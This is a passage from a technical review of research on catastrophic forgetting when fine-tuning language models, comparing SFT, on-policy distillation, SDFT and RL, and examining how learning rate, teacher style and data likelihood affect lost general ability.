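Removing the large model's general habits cut the loss of general ability from the SFT-trained teacher by about half without reducing mathematics performance. A smaller pair of models showed a similar improvement in general ability. With RL-trained teachers there was little to remove, because the student forgot very little in either case.

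The SFT-trained teachers also tended to produce text that was unlikely under the students. Over the first 128 tokens, responses from the SFT-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B had a perplexity of about 2.9 under the base model, compared with 1.3 for responses from the RL-trained version. The SFT-trained teacher was therefore both the more harmful target and the one further from the student, as in the digit experiment in *RL's Razor*. With on-policy sampling, the contexts came from the student's own outputs, but training still moved the student towards that distant target.

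One mismatch between teacher and student concerned only the first word of a solution. More than 99% of the written solutions began with "Okay" or "Alright", and the SFT-trained teachers had learned to begin the same way. The base students hardly ever did. To save memory, the program gave feedback only on the student's 16 most likely tokens, which didn't include the teacher's most likely openings. The teacher therefore penalised every opening the student was likely to use without favouring an alternative. When Xu and colleagues switched off the feedback on the first token alone, the students' mathematics scores rose by 3.36 points on average, and by 6.08 for Qwen2.5-7B. General ability changed by about half a point at most, so the mismatch hindered learning but had little to do with forgetting.

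### Teachers that move, teachers that know more and teachers that err

A teacher can also cause a collapse when all the training text is on-policy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. They compared GRPO with a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student that is given feedback on an attempt and scores each token in it. With a frozen teacher, self-distillation at first scored 56.4% on mathematics, against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4% and its tool-use score to 9.9%, while GRPO's final scores were higher than the original model's in every category. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student after each step, accuracy collapsed after the third task and stayed near zero.

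In a separate test on mathematics alone, training with the moving teacher lowered the model's average score on five benchmarks from 67.4% to 65.3%. Wang and colleagues then moved the teacher 40% of the way toward the student every ten steps and held it fixed in between, for roughly the same total movement. This version averaged 71.8%. The student wrote its own text in both versions. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to a feedback loop in which small fluctuations in the student pass into the teacher and then into the student's training targets. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had used similar update rates successfully in SDFT, so the safe rate evidently depends on the task and the kind of teacher.

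The results also depend on whether the teacher has new skills or new facts. In the synthetic experiments of *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), four student models trained on their own text with reverse KL. When the teacher had a new skill, all four students gave exactly correct answers more than 95% of the time after training. When the teacher had new facts, none got beyond about 30%. The remaining errors were at digits that depended on an unfamiliar fact, which the teacher predicted confidently but the student could only guess. This limit isn't universal, since SDFT taught a model facts about recent disasters, but SDFT worked best with forward KL.

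Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, isolated the teacher in another way, without training anything. They had Qwen3 students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters answer questions and then scored the same responses with eight different teacher setups. At points where the student might continue in several ways, they sampled many completions of each continuation and counted how often it led to a correct answer. This gives an ideal gradient for each token $v$:

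$$\pi_S(v)\left[\text{success rate after } v - \text{average success rate}\right]$$

Suppose the student picks each of two tokens half the time, and one leads to success 80% of the time and the other 40%. The average success rate is 60%, so the ideal gradient is +0.1 for the better token and −0.1 for the worse one. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between this gradient and the distillation gradient, so it ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions).

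The average alignment score on reading-comprehension questions was about 0.03. If every choice had been between two tokens, that would mean the teacher's guidance was in the right direction about 51% of the time. Teachers were more useful when the student's response was leading to a wrong answer. For the smaller student, the score on these questions was 0.044 on incorrect responses and 0.011 on correct ones. The best teacher also seemed to depend on the student. The smaller model got better guidance from a copy of itself that had seen a correct solution than from any larger model, while the 1.7-billion-parameter student got its highest score from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. However, the margins of error overlap too much for a firm ranking. The score also doesn't measure forgetting, because Armandpour and colleagues never updated the students.

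Errors in the teacher may be where the source of the text matters most. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model a teacher that follows a good policy but takes a random action with probability $\eta$ at each step. If $\eta$ is 0.2 and a solution has 31 steps, only about one demonstration in a thousand is free of random actions. They prove that the number of demonstrations needed to match the good policy grows exponentially with the length of the solution:

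$$n \gtrsim (1-\eta)^{-(H+2)} \times \frac{\log |\Pi|}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall in reward. If the student writes the solution and queries the teacher at each step, the requirement grows only polynomially with $H$. One bad suggestion from the teacher no longer spoils the rest of the example, because the next query starts from what the student has written so far.

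Sriraman and colleagues compared fixed demonstrations with on-policy distillation on long sums and GSM8K. With a clean teacher, fixed demonstrations were about as good as on-policy distillation. With a noisy teacher, their version of on-policy distillation was far more accurate than fixed demonstrations, and also more accurate than the standard on-policy method. The advantage came from the teacher's mistakes rather than from low likelihood under the student.

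## Repeating the comparisons with a better-tuned SFT baseline

Much of the forgetting that researchers have blamed on off-policy demonstrations disappears when SFT uses the same demonstrations with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size. Joshi and colleagues showed this in November 2026 by rerunning the SFT baselines from *Retaining by Doing* and from the paper that introduced Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). Piskorz and colleagues had already found that forgetting in distillation depends mainly on the learning rate, and the reruns extend that finding to ordinary SFT. On-policy training still did better on one of three tasks, and it worked across a wider range of settings.

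### Choosing settings by gain alone

Researchers usually fine-tune a model with several settings and keep the run that scores highest on the new task. This works well if nobody cares what else the model can do. When they do care, the last point of new-task accuracy can be very expensive. Joshi and colleagues therefore select runs by the sum of two changes:

$$U = \left(A_{\text{new}}^{\text{after}} - A_{\text{new}}^{\text{before}}\right) + \left(A_{\text{prior}}^{\text{after}} - A_{\text{prior}}^{\text{before}}\right)$$

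Here $A_{\text{new}}$ is accuracy on the new task and $A_{\text{prior}}$ is average accuracy on tests of older abilities. Two of the SFT runs show how the choice of criterion matters. Both trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two epochs on the tool-use demonstrations from the SDFT paper, and the scores are averages over three seeds.

| | Before training | Rate 1×10⁻⁵, batch 16 | Rate 5×10⁻⁵, batch 64 |
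|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 41.24 | 66.32 | 67.35 |
| Older abilities | 64.97 | 63.54 | 54.26 |
| Gain | – | 25.08 | 26.11 |
| Change in older abilities | – | −1.43 | −10.71 |
| Sum $U$ | – | 23.65 | 15.40 |

Selecting by tool-use score alone favors the run with the higher learning rate. The run with the lower rate scores 1.03 points lower on tool use, or one question out of 97, but keeps 9.27 points more of the older abilities. Most of that difference comes from tests that require free-form answers. The final IFEval score was 69.9 at the lower rate and 40.1 at the higher rate, while MMLU scores differed by only about a point.

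The sum gives one new task the same weight as the average over many old ones, so it can hide a large loss in a single ability. An SDFT run selected this way for chemistry lost only 3.2 points on average but 15.6 on IFEval. Joshi and colleagues also select runs a second way, by setting a limit on the average loss and picking the run with the largest gain within it.

### The published baselines, rerun

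For the comparison with GRPO, Joshi and colleagues used the training data and evaluation code that Chen and colleagues released. They first ran SFT at the learning rate in the released script, then changed only the learning rate and batch size. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the change in older abilities, in percentage points.

| Model and training task | SFT, original rate | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
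|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The first row was the worst case of SFT forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*. With gentler settings, SFT learned more and forgot nothing on average. Both runs used the same correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model as demonstrations, so they were equally unlikely under Llama before fine-tuning. Unlikely demonstrations are therefore not enough to cause severe forgetting.

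The gentler run used a fifth of the learning rate, but its batch size of 16 instead of 128 gave it eight times as many updates over the same two epochs. Its learning rates summed to about 1.6 times those of the other run, so it did not simply train less. The size of individual steps seems to matter more than their total.

GRPO still preserved more of the 1-billion-parameter model's older abilities, and the larger model gained about three points more on instruction following with GRPO than with gentle SFT. The comparison also favours SFT somewhat, because Joshi and colleagues adjusted SFT's settings for retention but ran GRPO at a single learning rate and batch size. They left out Countdown, where Chen and colleagues had also found large losses, because the released demonstrations contain no reasoning.

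The sequential experiment from the SDFT paper gave a similar result. Joshi and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry and then on tool use, with a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 32 throughout. SFT reached 64.3% on tool use but lost most of the benefit of its chemistry training, as the SDFT paper had reported. They then lowered the learning rate to 1×10⁻⁵ and the batch size to 16 for the tool-use stage only. With these settings, SFT learned both tasks and kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as SDFT did. SFT also avoided catastrophic forgetting in a longer sequence that ended with legal questions.

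The SDFT researchers confirmed the learning rate they had used in the sequential experiment and their use of forward KL. Even so, Joshi and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the full extent of forgetting that the SDFT paper reports for SFT, and they don't know why.

*RL's Razor* is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because its conclusions don't rest on a single SFT baseline, and Joshi and colleagues did not rerun its comparison with RL. The two papers disagree about chemistry, though. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT models of every size lost substantial older ability when they reached high accuracy on chemistry questions. Joshi and colleagues gained 34.6 points on the same benchmark and lost 1.4 points on older abilities. They used a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵, which is within the range Shenfeld and colleagues searched, so the learning rate alone can't explain the disagreement.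 It might come from differences in the demonstrations, the batch size or the tests of older abilities.

### SFT and SDFT after the same tuning

Joshi and colleagues then fully tuned both methods on chemistry, tool use and questions from the US Multistate Bar Examination. They tried seven learning rates from 5×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻⁴ and three batch sizes. For SDFT, they also tried two speeds for the moving teacher, which doubled the number of attempts. They measured older abilities on their full set of nine categories. They then ran a slightly smaller search on a 14-billion-parameter model. The table shows the runs with the highest $U$.

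| Model and task | SFT: gain / loss | SDFT: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chemistry | 26.5 / 1.3 | 29.8 / 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, tool use | 7.6 / 1.6 | 6.9 / 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, bar exam | 19.9 / 5.3 | 24.6 / 3.0 |

The two methods perform similarly on chemistry and tool use. The tool-use figures are less reliable, because the researchers selected the runs using the same 97 questions on which they report results. For the other tasks, they used separate validation questions.

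SDFT clearly beat SFT on the bar exam, learning more and forgetting less at both model sizes. When older abilities were allowed to drop by at most three points, SDFT raised the 7-billion-parameter model's bar exam score by 18.5 points and SFT raised it by 7.3. Much of the difference in forgetting between the selected runs was in mathematics. Legal training with SFT cut the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark by 19 points, compared with 2 for SDFT, though both lost about 23 points on IFEval. Many of the test questions are reworded training questions, so bar exam accuracy partly measures recall.

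SDFT could also lose older abilities when the researchers chose its settings by new-task accuracy alone. On the bar exam, SDFT then gained 0.1 points on the new task and lost 3.1 points on older abilities. SFT's worst case was chemistry, where it gained 2.2 points and lost 7.1.

### A wider range of safe settings

Part of SDFT's remaining advantage is stability, meaning that its results vary less with the training settings. Joshi and colleagues call a drop of more than 2 points mild forgetting and a drop of more than 12 catastrophic. On all three tasks, the range of learning rates that caused mild but not catastrophic forgetting was wider for SDFT than for SFT. Once forgetting became catastrophic, SDFT also deteriorated less than SFT, especially on tool use and the bar exam. A developer who can afford only a few runs is therefore less likely to ruin a model with SDFT, although each run costs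 more.

On-policy text did not prevent damage at 1×10⁻⁴, the highest learning rate in the search. Average scores on the free-form tests fell by 20 to 49 points across the three tasks and two methods, while scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by 3 to 8 points. Some of the damage may therefore be to the model's ability to produce a usable answer rather than to its underlying knowledge.

SDFT may also tolerate large steps for reasons other than on-policy sampling. Its full-distribution targets or its moving teacher could make those steps less harmful.

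Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and several measures of how far the parameters had moved, and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't. The most direct safeguard against such forgetting is to test older abilities during tuning, which can take fairly little compute. For Qwen2.5-7B, testing on just MMLU, MATH and one safety test led to the same settings as testing on all nine categories, for both methods and all three tasks. A step-by-step search for SFT tried only four of the 21 combinations of settings. It found the best combination for chemistry and tool use, and one that was 2.7 points worse in $U$ for the bar exam.

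*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tunes the on-policy baseline as well. It compares its own method with SDFT at five or six learning rates, to rule out the possibility that a poorly chosen rate had hurt SDFT's results.

### Earlier warnings about the learning rate

The link between large learning rates and forgetting is older than the debate about on-policy data. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) found that BERT, an early language model, needed a low learning rate such as 2×10⁻⁵ to avoid catastrophic forgetting. At 4×10⁻⁴, training failed to converge.

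Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) brought the point into the current debate in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They trained small models on worked solutions to problems from MedCalc, a set of medical calculations based on patient notes. The general score averages IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval.

| Model | Rate 1×10⁻⁶: medical / general | Rate 5×10⁻⁶: medical / general |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 / 62.0 | 54.6 / 33.4 |
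| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 / 78.4 | 57.8 / 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 / 67.3 | 55.1 / 26.6 |

On average, the higher learning rate raised medical scores by 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31 points. The safe rate varies between setups. Here 5×10⁻⁶ did severe damage, but Joshi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry at six times that rate, and it lost little general ability.

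Lin and colleagues also tested a weighted loss, TALR, which multiplies each token's loss by $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the token's probability and $\tau$ controls the strength. Setting $\tau = 1$ gives the DFT weight. At the higher learning rate, TALR averaged 54.2 in medicine and 50.2 in general ability. Plain SFT at the lower rate averaged 53.4 and 69.2. Lowering the learning rate therefore preserved far more general ability than giving unlikely tokens less weight, while the medical score was less than a point lower. Using TALR at the lower rate raised general ability to 71.7 but reduced the medical score to 50.1.

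### Why large steps forget more

A low learning rate might preserve old abilities only because the model learns less. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) controlled for this in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* by comparing models at the same training loss. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each on chat data, using a range of constant learning rates. At any given loss, the models trained at higher rates had lower general scores, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the original model.

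To see why, Rofin and colleagues examined points partway along single updates. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the length of the step, but each further increase in length lowered the loss by less. In an invented example, a step of length $s$ lowers the loss by $s - s^2/2$ and rotates the representations by $s$. One step of 0.8 then lowers the loss by 0.48 and rotates them by 0.8. Five steps of 0.1 lower the loss by about as much, 0.475, if each starts under similar conditions, and the total rotation is at most 0.5. Large steps therefore rotate the representations more for a similar drop in loss, and the extra rotation disturbs more of what the model knew.

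The amount of waste depends on the sharpness of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the parameters move. Rofin and colleagues argue that lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining makes the loss sharper, so a fine-tuning step of the same size does more harm. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports this with the finding that pretraining that favours flatter regions reduced later forgetting. Neither explanation involves the source of the demonstrations.

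The damage can appear suddenly as settings become more aggressive. *Learning-Forgetting Optimality in Supervised Finetuning* describes two regimes across models and methods. In one, forgetting increases steadily with learning. The other is a cliff, where a change in training settings suddenly produces catastrophic forgetting without any extra learning, and standard remedies help little. The tool-use runs with Qwen2.5-7B look like the cliff, while the bar exam looks more like the gradual trade-off.

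### When a lower rate is not enough

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting with diminishing returns, and at the low end, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed. Models that had little spare capacity after long pretraining forgot English even when the researchers penalised changes to their predictions on English text.

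Marek and colleagues could keep a high learning rate by mixing in text that the model had generated before fine-tuning. The demonstrations stayed off-policy, and the model's own text served only to preserve its earlier predictions. In a larger test, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A KL penalty on changes to the model's predictions nearly eliminated forgetting, whether they applied it to the model's own text or to another developer's pretraining data. When they instead trained the model to reproduce that outside data token by token, it forgot more than with no extra text. The outside text was the same in both cases, so the harm came from training the model to reproduce that text instead of preserving its earlier predictions.

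New facts are a harder test for a low learning rate, because the model has to learn tokens it could not have predicted. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. The table gives accuracy on the new facts and the average change on four general tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
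|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 / – | 52.8 / – |
| SFT | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| SFT, small fixed rate | 65.8 / −1.5 | 69.5 / −1.4 |
| DFT | 55.8 / −1.1 | 58.8 / −4.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |

A small rate prevented most of the forgetting but also much of the learning. FINCH, the method that Prashant and colleagues propose, leaves the loss alone and changes the learning rate during the run:

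$$\eta = \frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\text{recent average loss}}}$$

FINCH's learning rate rises as the loss falls, up to a cap, and is twice as high at a loss of 1 as at a loss of 4. Although unlikely tokens keep their full weight within each batch, the model learned the facts with almost no forgetting. However, Prashant and colleagues chose each baseline's settings by new-task accuracy, a weakness that Joshi and colleagues criticise, so an intermediate fixed rate with more steps might have come closer to FINCH.

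Their theory bounds the forgetting in one step by roughly a constant times $\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{L}$ is the current loss, so less likely demonstrations call for a smaller learning rate. The bound is loose for very unlikely tokens, because $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$ keeps growing as a token's probability falls, while the logit gradient levels off.

In one case, a lower learning rate led to a larger drop in instruction following. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning demonstrations for one epoch. Its IFEval score fell from 64.2 to 54.3 at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, and to 40.5 at 1×10⁻⁵. A second epoch at the lower rate raised the score only to 41.6.

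A possible explanation is that some forgetting is temporary, and a slow run may stop before the model recovers. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found that models learning new facts lost some ability at first, then regained part of it once they had learned the facts. Changing the learning rate and batch size changed the number of training steps to the low point by a factor of three, but the low point always came at about the same accuracy on the new facts. Higher learning rates made the drop deeper. When forgetting is measured after a fixed number of epochs, different runs can therefore be at different stages of recovery.

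### Unlikely data and the size of a safe step

Joshi and colleagues changed the training settings and kept the demonstrations fixed. Their results rule out the claim that SFT on off-policy text must cause severe forgetting. They do not show that unlikely text is harmless, because a low learning rate could be preventing harm that the text would otherwise cause.

Lin and colleagues offer a theory in which exactly this happens. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the largest step that keeps forgetting below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$:

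$$\lambda_{\max} \propto \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{s}}$$

Here $s$ is the average number of low-probability tokens in a demonstration. Four times as many unlikely tokens would halve the safe step. On this view, the learning rate and the likelihood of the data are compatible explanations, and off-policy text would narrow the range of safe learning rates. The wider range that Joshi and colleagues found for SDFT fits that prediction, although SDFT differs from SFT in both its targets and its text.

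Lin and colleagues' evidence for the formula comes from a task that classifies products in an online shop. When the demonstrations contained reasoning, a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶ balanced learning and forgetting better than 5×10⁻⁶. When they contained only the final label, the two rates did about equally well. Removing the reasoning removes unlikely tokens, but it also makes the responses much shorter and leaves no style of reasoning to copy. A cleaner test would keep the task and response length fixed, vary only how likely the responses are under the model, and repeat the comparison at several learning rates.

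## Tests of whether low likelihood predicts the damage

Average perplexity poorly predicts how much damage a set of demonstrations will do. In the most direct test, the demonstrations' perplexity under the model correlated only weakly with its loss of ability, and some text with even higher perplexity did much less harm. However, the probability of a single surprising word has predicted one kind of damage well, so low likelihood explains damage better for individual tokens than for whole datasets.

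### Training on other models' chat answers

In May 2026, researchers directly tested whether low likelihood predicts the damage. The title of PulseAugur's news summary, *Off-model SFT degrades AI capabilities by forcing unfamiliar reasoning styles*, gives their main conclusion. Off-model text is off-policy text from a different model, not from the same model at an earlier stage or under another prompt.

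The researchers used LoRA to train Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' answers to Alpaca, a set of general chat requests. They tested each trained model on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500 and a collection of olympiad problems. The trained models mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some became much worse at mathematics, especially on harder problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from Alpaca made no difference.

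The damage varied widely between student-teacher pairs, but it correlated only weakly with the perplexity of the teacher's answers under the student. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers that Llama-3.1-8B had written to continue a given sequence. These lists had higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less harm.

The number lists have high perplexity because the model is unsure which number comes next, and nothing in them contradicts a confident prediction. If a model treats all 900 three-digit numbers as equally likely, every number has a loss of 6.8, even if the model wrote it. The result therefore counts against perplexity as a predictor, but not against the narrower idea of Diao and colleagues that harm comes from tokens the model finds unlikely when it is confident in a different token. The lists were also short and contained no reasoning.

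With 200 problems per benchmark, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Noise of this size weakens any correlation, so a weak correlation doesn't prove that perplexity has no effect.

### Weaker teachers and noisy weights

Qwen models lost ability even when they trained on answers from the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the damage does not come only from imitating teachers that are worse at mathematics. Across all pairs, a line fitted to the results predicted substantial damage even from a teacher exactly as good as the student. A weaker teacher may still do more harm, but most of that trend came from the Llama models, which were bad at mathematics and tended to damage other students. Without them, the correlation between damage and the gap in ability fell to 0.389.

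Another possibility is that unfamiliar text pushes the parameters in roughly random directions, so training acts like adding noise. That should damage the model in every context. To test this, the researchers trained students on an equal mixture of their own answers and the teacher's. The system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, labeled the student's own answers as mode A and the teacher's as mode B. After training, the students did worse in mode B but not in mode A.

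Both modes use the same parameters, so the fact that students kept their ability in mode A is strong evidence against random damage. It doesn't show that the harm stays contained in ordinary off-model training, because the mode A examples taught the student to keep its old behaviour. When the researchers trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, the two Qwen students again kept their ability in mode A, but Llama-3.3-70B lost ability in both modes. The researchers suggest this happened because its answers were hard to tell apart from those of its teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, but they couldn't explain why that would matter only without LoRA.

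### An unfamiliar reasoning style

The researchers favour the explanation that the student adopts the teacher's reasoning style (its habitual phrases, order of steps, checks and layout) and then reasons badly in it. For example, Qwen models normally format mathematics with LaTeX and markdown, but stopped doing so after training on Llama-3.1-8B's chat answers.

The best evidence that the damaged students still had most of their ability is how easily it came back. After the students had trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the researchers gave them a little more training on chat answers that the students had written before the damage. This usually restored their original performance quickly. The students could hardly have relearned olympiad mathematics from a few unrelated chat answers.

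Prefilling, which means supplying the opening of an answer for the model to continue, also helped. The researchers gave damaged Qwen models openings written by the original Qwen. They also gave Qwen openings to Llama models, because an opening can help any model by supplying part of the solution. The damaged Qwen models improved much faster than the Llama models, which suggests that the openings also restored the Qwen models' earlier way of working.

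Two further experiments tried to keep the teacher's style out of the student's reasoning. The first used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can answer directly or reason first. These models lost less ability when the researchers trained them on off-model answers without reasoning and then tested them with reasoning switched on. In the second, the researchers included ten of the teacher's answers in the system prompt during training but not during testing, so that the student could associate the new style with the prompt instead of adopting it everywhere. This reduced the damage in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but helped Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B less. Putting a different model's answers in the prompt never prevented the damage.

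The researchers find the evidence convincing as a whole, though they consider each piece weak on its own. Some results fit less well with the ability being fully intact. If it were, a damaged student should catch up with the original model when both get many attempts at each problem. With up to 64 attempts on olympiad problems, the gap narrowed but didn't close. RL on those problems didn't consistently restore performance either, although the researchers suspect that better settings would help. After training that updated all the parameters, the students' own earlier answers repaired the Qwen models completely but Llama-3.3-70B only partly.

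These experiments varied the student, the teacher and the text, but not the learning rate. They therefore can't show whether training on the same answers at a lower learning rate would have avoided the damage, as it did in the reruns by Joshi and colleagues.

### The same model under another prompt

Training on a new style did little harm when the model had written the text itself. The researchers asked each model to answer chat requests like a pirate, then trained it on those answers without the pirate instruction. These answers were off-policy and presumably very unlikely under the ordinary prompt. The models lost little or no ability except on IFEval, where talking like a pirate can break the instructions.

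This complicates the style explanation, because pirate talk is an obvious change of style. A pirate answer from Qwen probably still follows Qwen's usual steps in different words, while an answer from Llama may differ in its steps too. If so, the harm comes from unfamiliar reasoning rather than unfamiliar vocabulary.

Training a model on its own text can still damage it, however. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the reasoning model got much worse at mathematics after training on solutions it had written while able to see the answer. Those solutions left out most of its usual exploration and checking. The two results are consistent if the damage depends on whether the training text preserves the way the model solves problems.

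### Solutions that were harder to fit but taught more

Fine-tuning on text that a model predicts less well can give better results. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected correct solutions to the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained four student models on each set of solutions with the same settings. The training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and at about 0.6 on gpt-oss-120b's, or perplexities of roughly 1.3 and 1.8. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

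| Student | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 (lower loss) | Trained on gpt-oss-120b (higher loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

Choosing the teacher by training loss would have given the worse result for every student. Neither longer training nor a higher limit on answer length closed the gap. The comparison covers only skill in the trained subject and does not measure forgetting. The losses also reflect how hard the text remained to predict during training rather than how unlikely it was beforehand.

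The average loss was misleading because most tokens were easy to predict. After training, about 75% of the tokens in DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a loss below 0.1. Words that steer the reasoning were much harder to predict, such as "perhaps" and "another" in DeepSeek-R1's solutions or "thus" and "yields" in gpt-oss-120b's. Average losses on a selection of these words were fairly close, at 1.53 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.78 for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a lower overall loss mainly because they contained more routine text, such as simple arithmetic.

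The same dilution can hide a few harmful tokens in an ordinary training set. Suppose a demonstration has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 have a probability of 0.99 and ten have a probability of 0.001. Its perplexity is 1.08. Another demonstration, in which all 1,000 tokens have a probability of 0.9, has a higher perplexity of 1.11, although none of its tokens is surprising. A small number of tokens could therefore do serious harm even if perplexity correlates only weakly with damage.

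Li and colleagues attribute the difference between their two teachers to how they reason. They had a language model label each step and found that 33% of DeepSeek-R1's steps proposed a new approach, compared with 23% of gpt-oss-120b's. DeepSeek-R1 often moved from one idea to the next without developing either, and its students learned to do the same.

To test this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B on only the half of DeepSeek-R1's solutions with the smallest share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Its average rose from 57.4 to 59.6, whereas training on the half with the largest share lowered it to 56.2. Removing the longest fifth of the solutions lowered it to 54.5, so the benefit didn't come from shorter text. The filter recovered less than half of the gap between the two teachers, so there may be other causes.

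### Style without a difference in likelihood

In real text, changing the style usually changes the likelihood too, but a simple mathematical model can separate the two. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* whether fitting a teacher's style can cause forgetting when every demonstration is correct.

In their model, each answer is a single token, and several tokens can have the same meaning. Suppose "yes" and "yep" form one class, and "no" and "nope" form the other. A token's score is the sum of a part $c$ that its class shares and a part $b$ that reflects its style. The model picks the token with the highest score, so it gives an affirmative answer when

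$$c_{\text{yes}} - c_{\text{no}} + \max_{a \in \text{yes class}} b_a - \max_{a \in \text{no class}} b_a > 0$$

If the correct answer is negative, with $c_{\text{yes}} = 0$ and $c_{\text{no}} = 1$, a model without style preferences answers correctly. Training it on a teacher that always writes "yes" and never "yep", but uses "no" and "nope" equally often, might raise the style part of "yes" to 1.5 and lower that of "yep" to −1.5. The left-hand side would then be $0 - 1 + 1.5 - 0 = 0.5$, so the model would wrongly answer "yes".

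Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can cause such errors on a task the model had already mastered. The proof requires the new prompts to have a nonzero average and the teacher's preference to be stronger in one class than in the other. RL with exact gradients rewards all correct tokens equally, so it creates no style preference and keeps perfect accuracy.

The likelihood of the demonstrations can't predict this forgetting. Suppose six correct tokens share a probability of 0.9 equally before training, so each has a probability of 0.15 and a loss of 1.90. The loss is then the same for a teacher that always picks one of these tokens and a teacher that uses all six equally often, but on average only the first makes the model's style drift. The KL divergence from the teacher to the starting model does differ, at 1.90 for the first teacher and 0.11 for the second. This agrees with the digit experiment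 in *RL's Razor*, where varied correct labels caused less forgetting than a single fixed label.

In simulations with eight tasks and teachers that had no style preferences, the difference between SFT and RL disappeared under exact average gradients, but SFT still made more errors with gradients from individual examples. The proof covers only a limited period of training, because the errors eventually shrink to zero if training with exact gradients continues with small enough steps. The theory shows that style can cause forgetting, but it doesn't confirm the explanation of the off-model experiments, because choosing between interchangeable tokens is much simpler than adopting another model's way of reasoning.

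### Comparing models with different vocabularies

Loss per token is even less reliable for comparing different models. In *A Deafening Silence* (October 2026), Han, Song and Park continued the pretraining of several models on Korean, code or mathematics, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on text from other areas. A base model's loss per token on the new text did not help to explain why some models forgot more than others.

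Part of the problem is that models split text into tokens differently. If one model encodes a word as a single token with a loss of 6, and another encodes it as three tokens with losses of 4, 2 and 1.5, the second has the higher total loss but an average of only 2.5 per token. OLMo-2-1B had a loss of 2.59 per token on Korean and 2.46 on English, so it seemed to predict both almost equally well. Per byte, its loss was 1.93 times as high on Korean, the largest ratio of the four model families. But even the per-byte figures failed to predict which models would forget most.

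Counting tokens worked better within a single model. Han and colleagues calculated what share of the tokens in the older kinds of text appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. The table shows this share and the rise in loss for the Pythia models.

| New data | Share of rare or missing tokens | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
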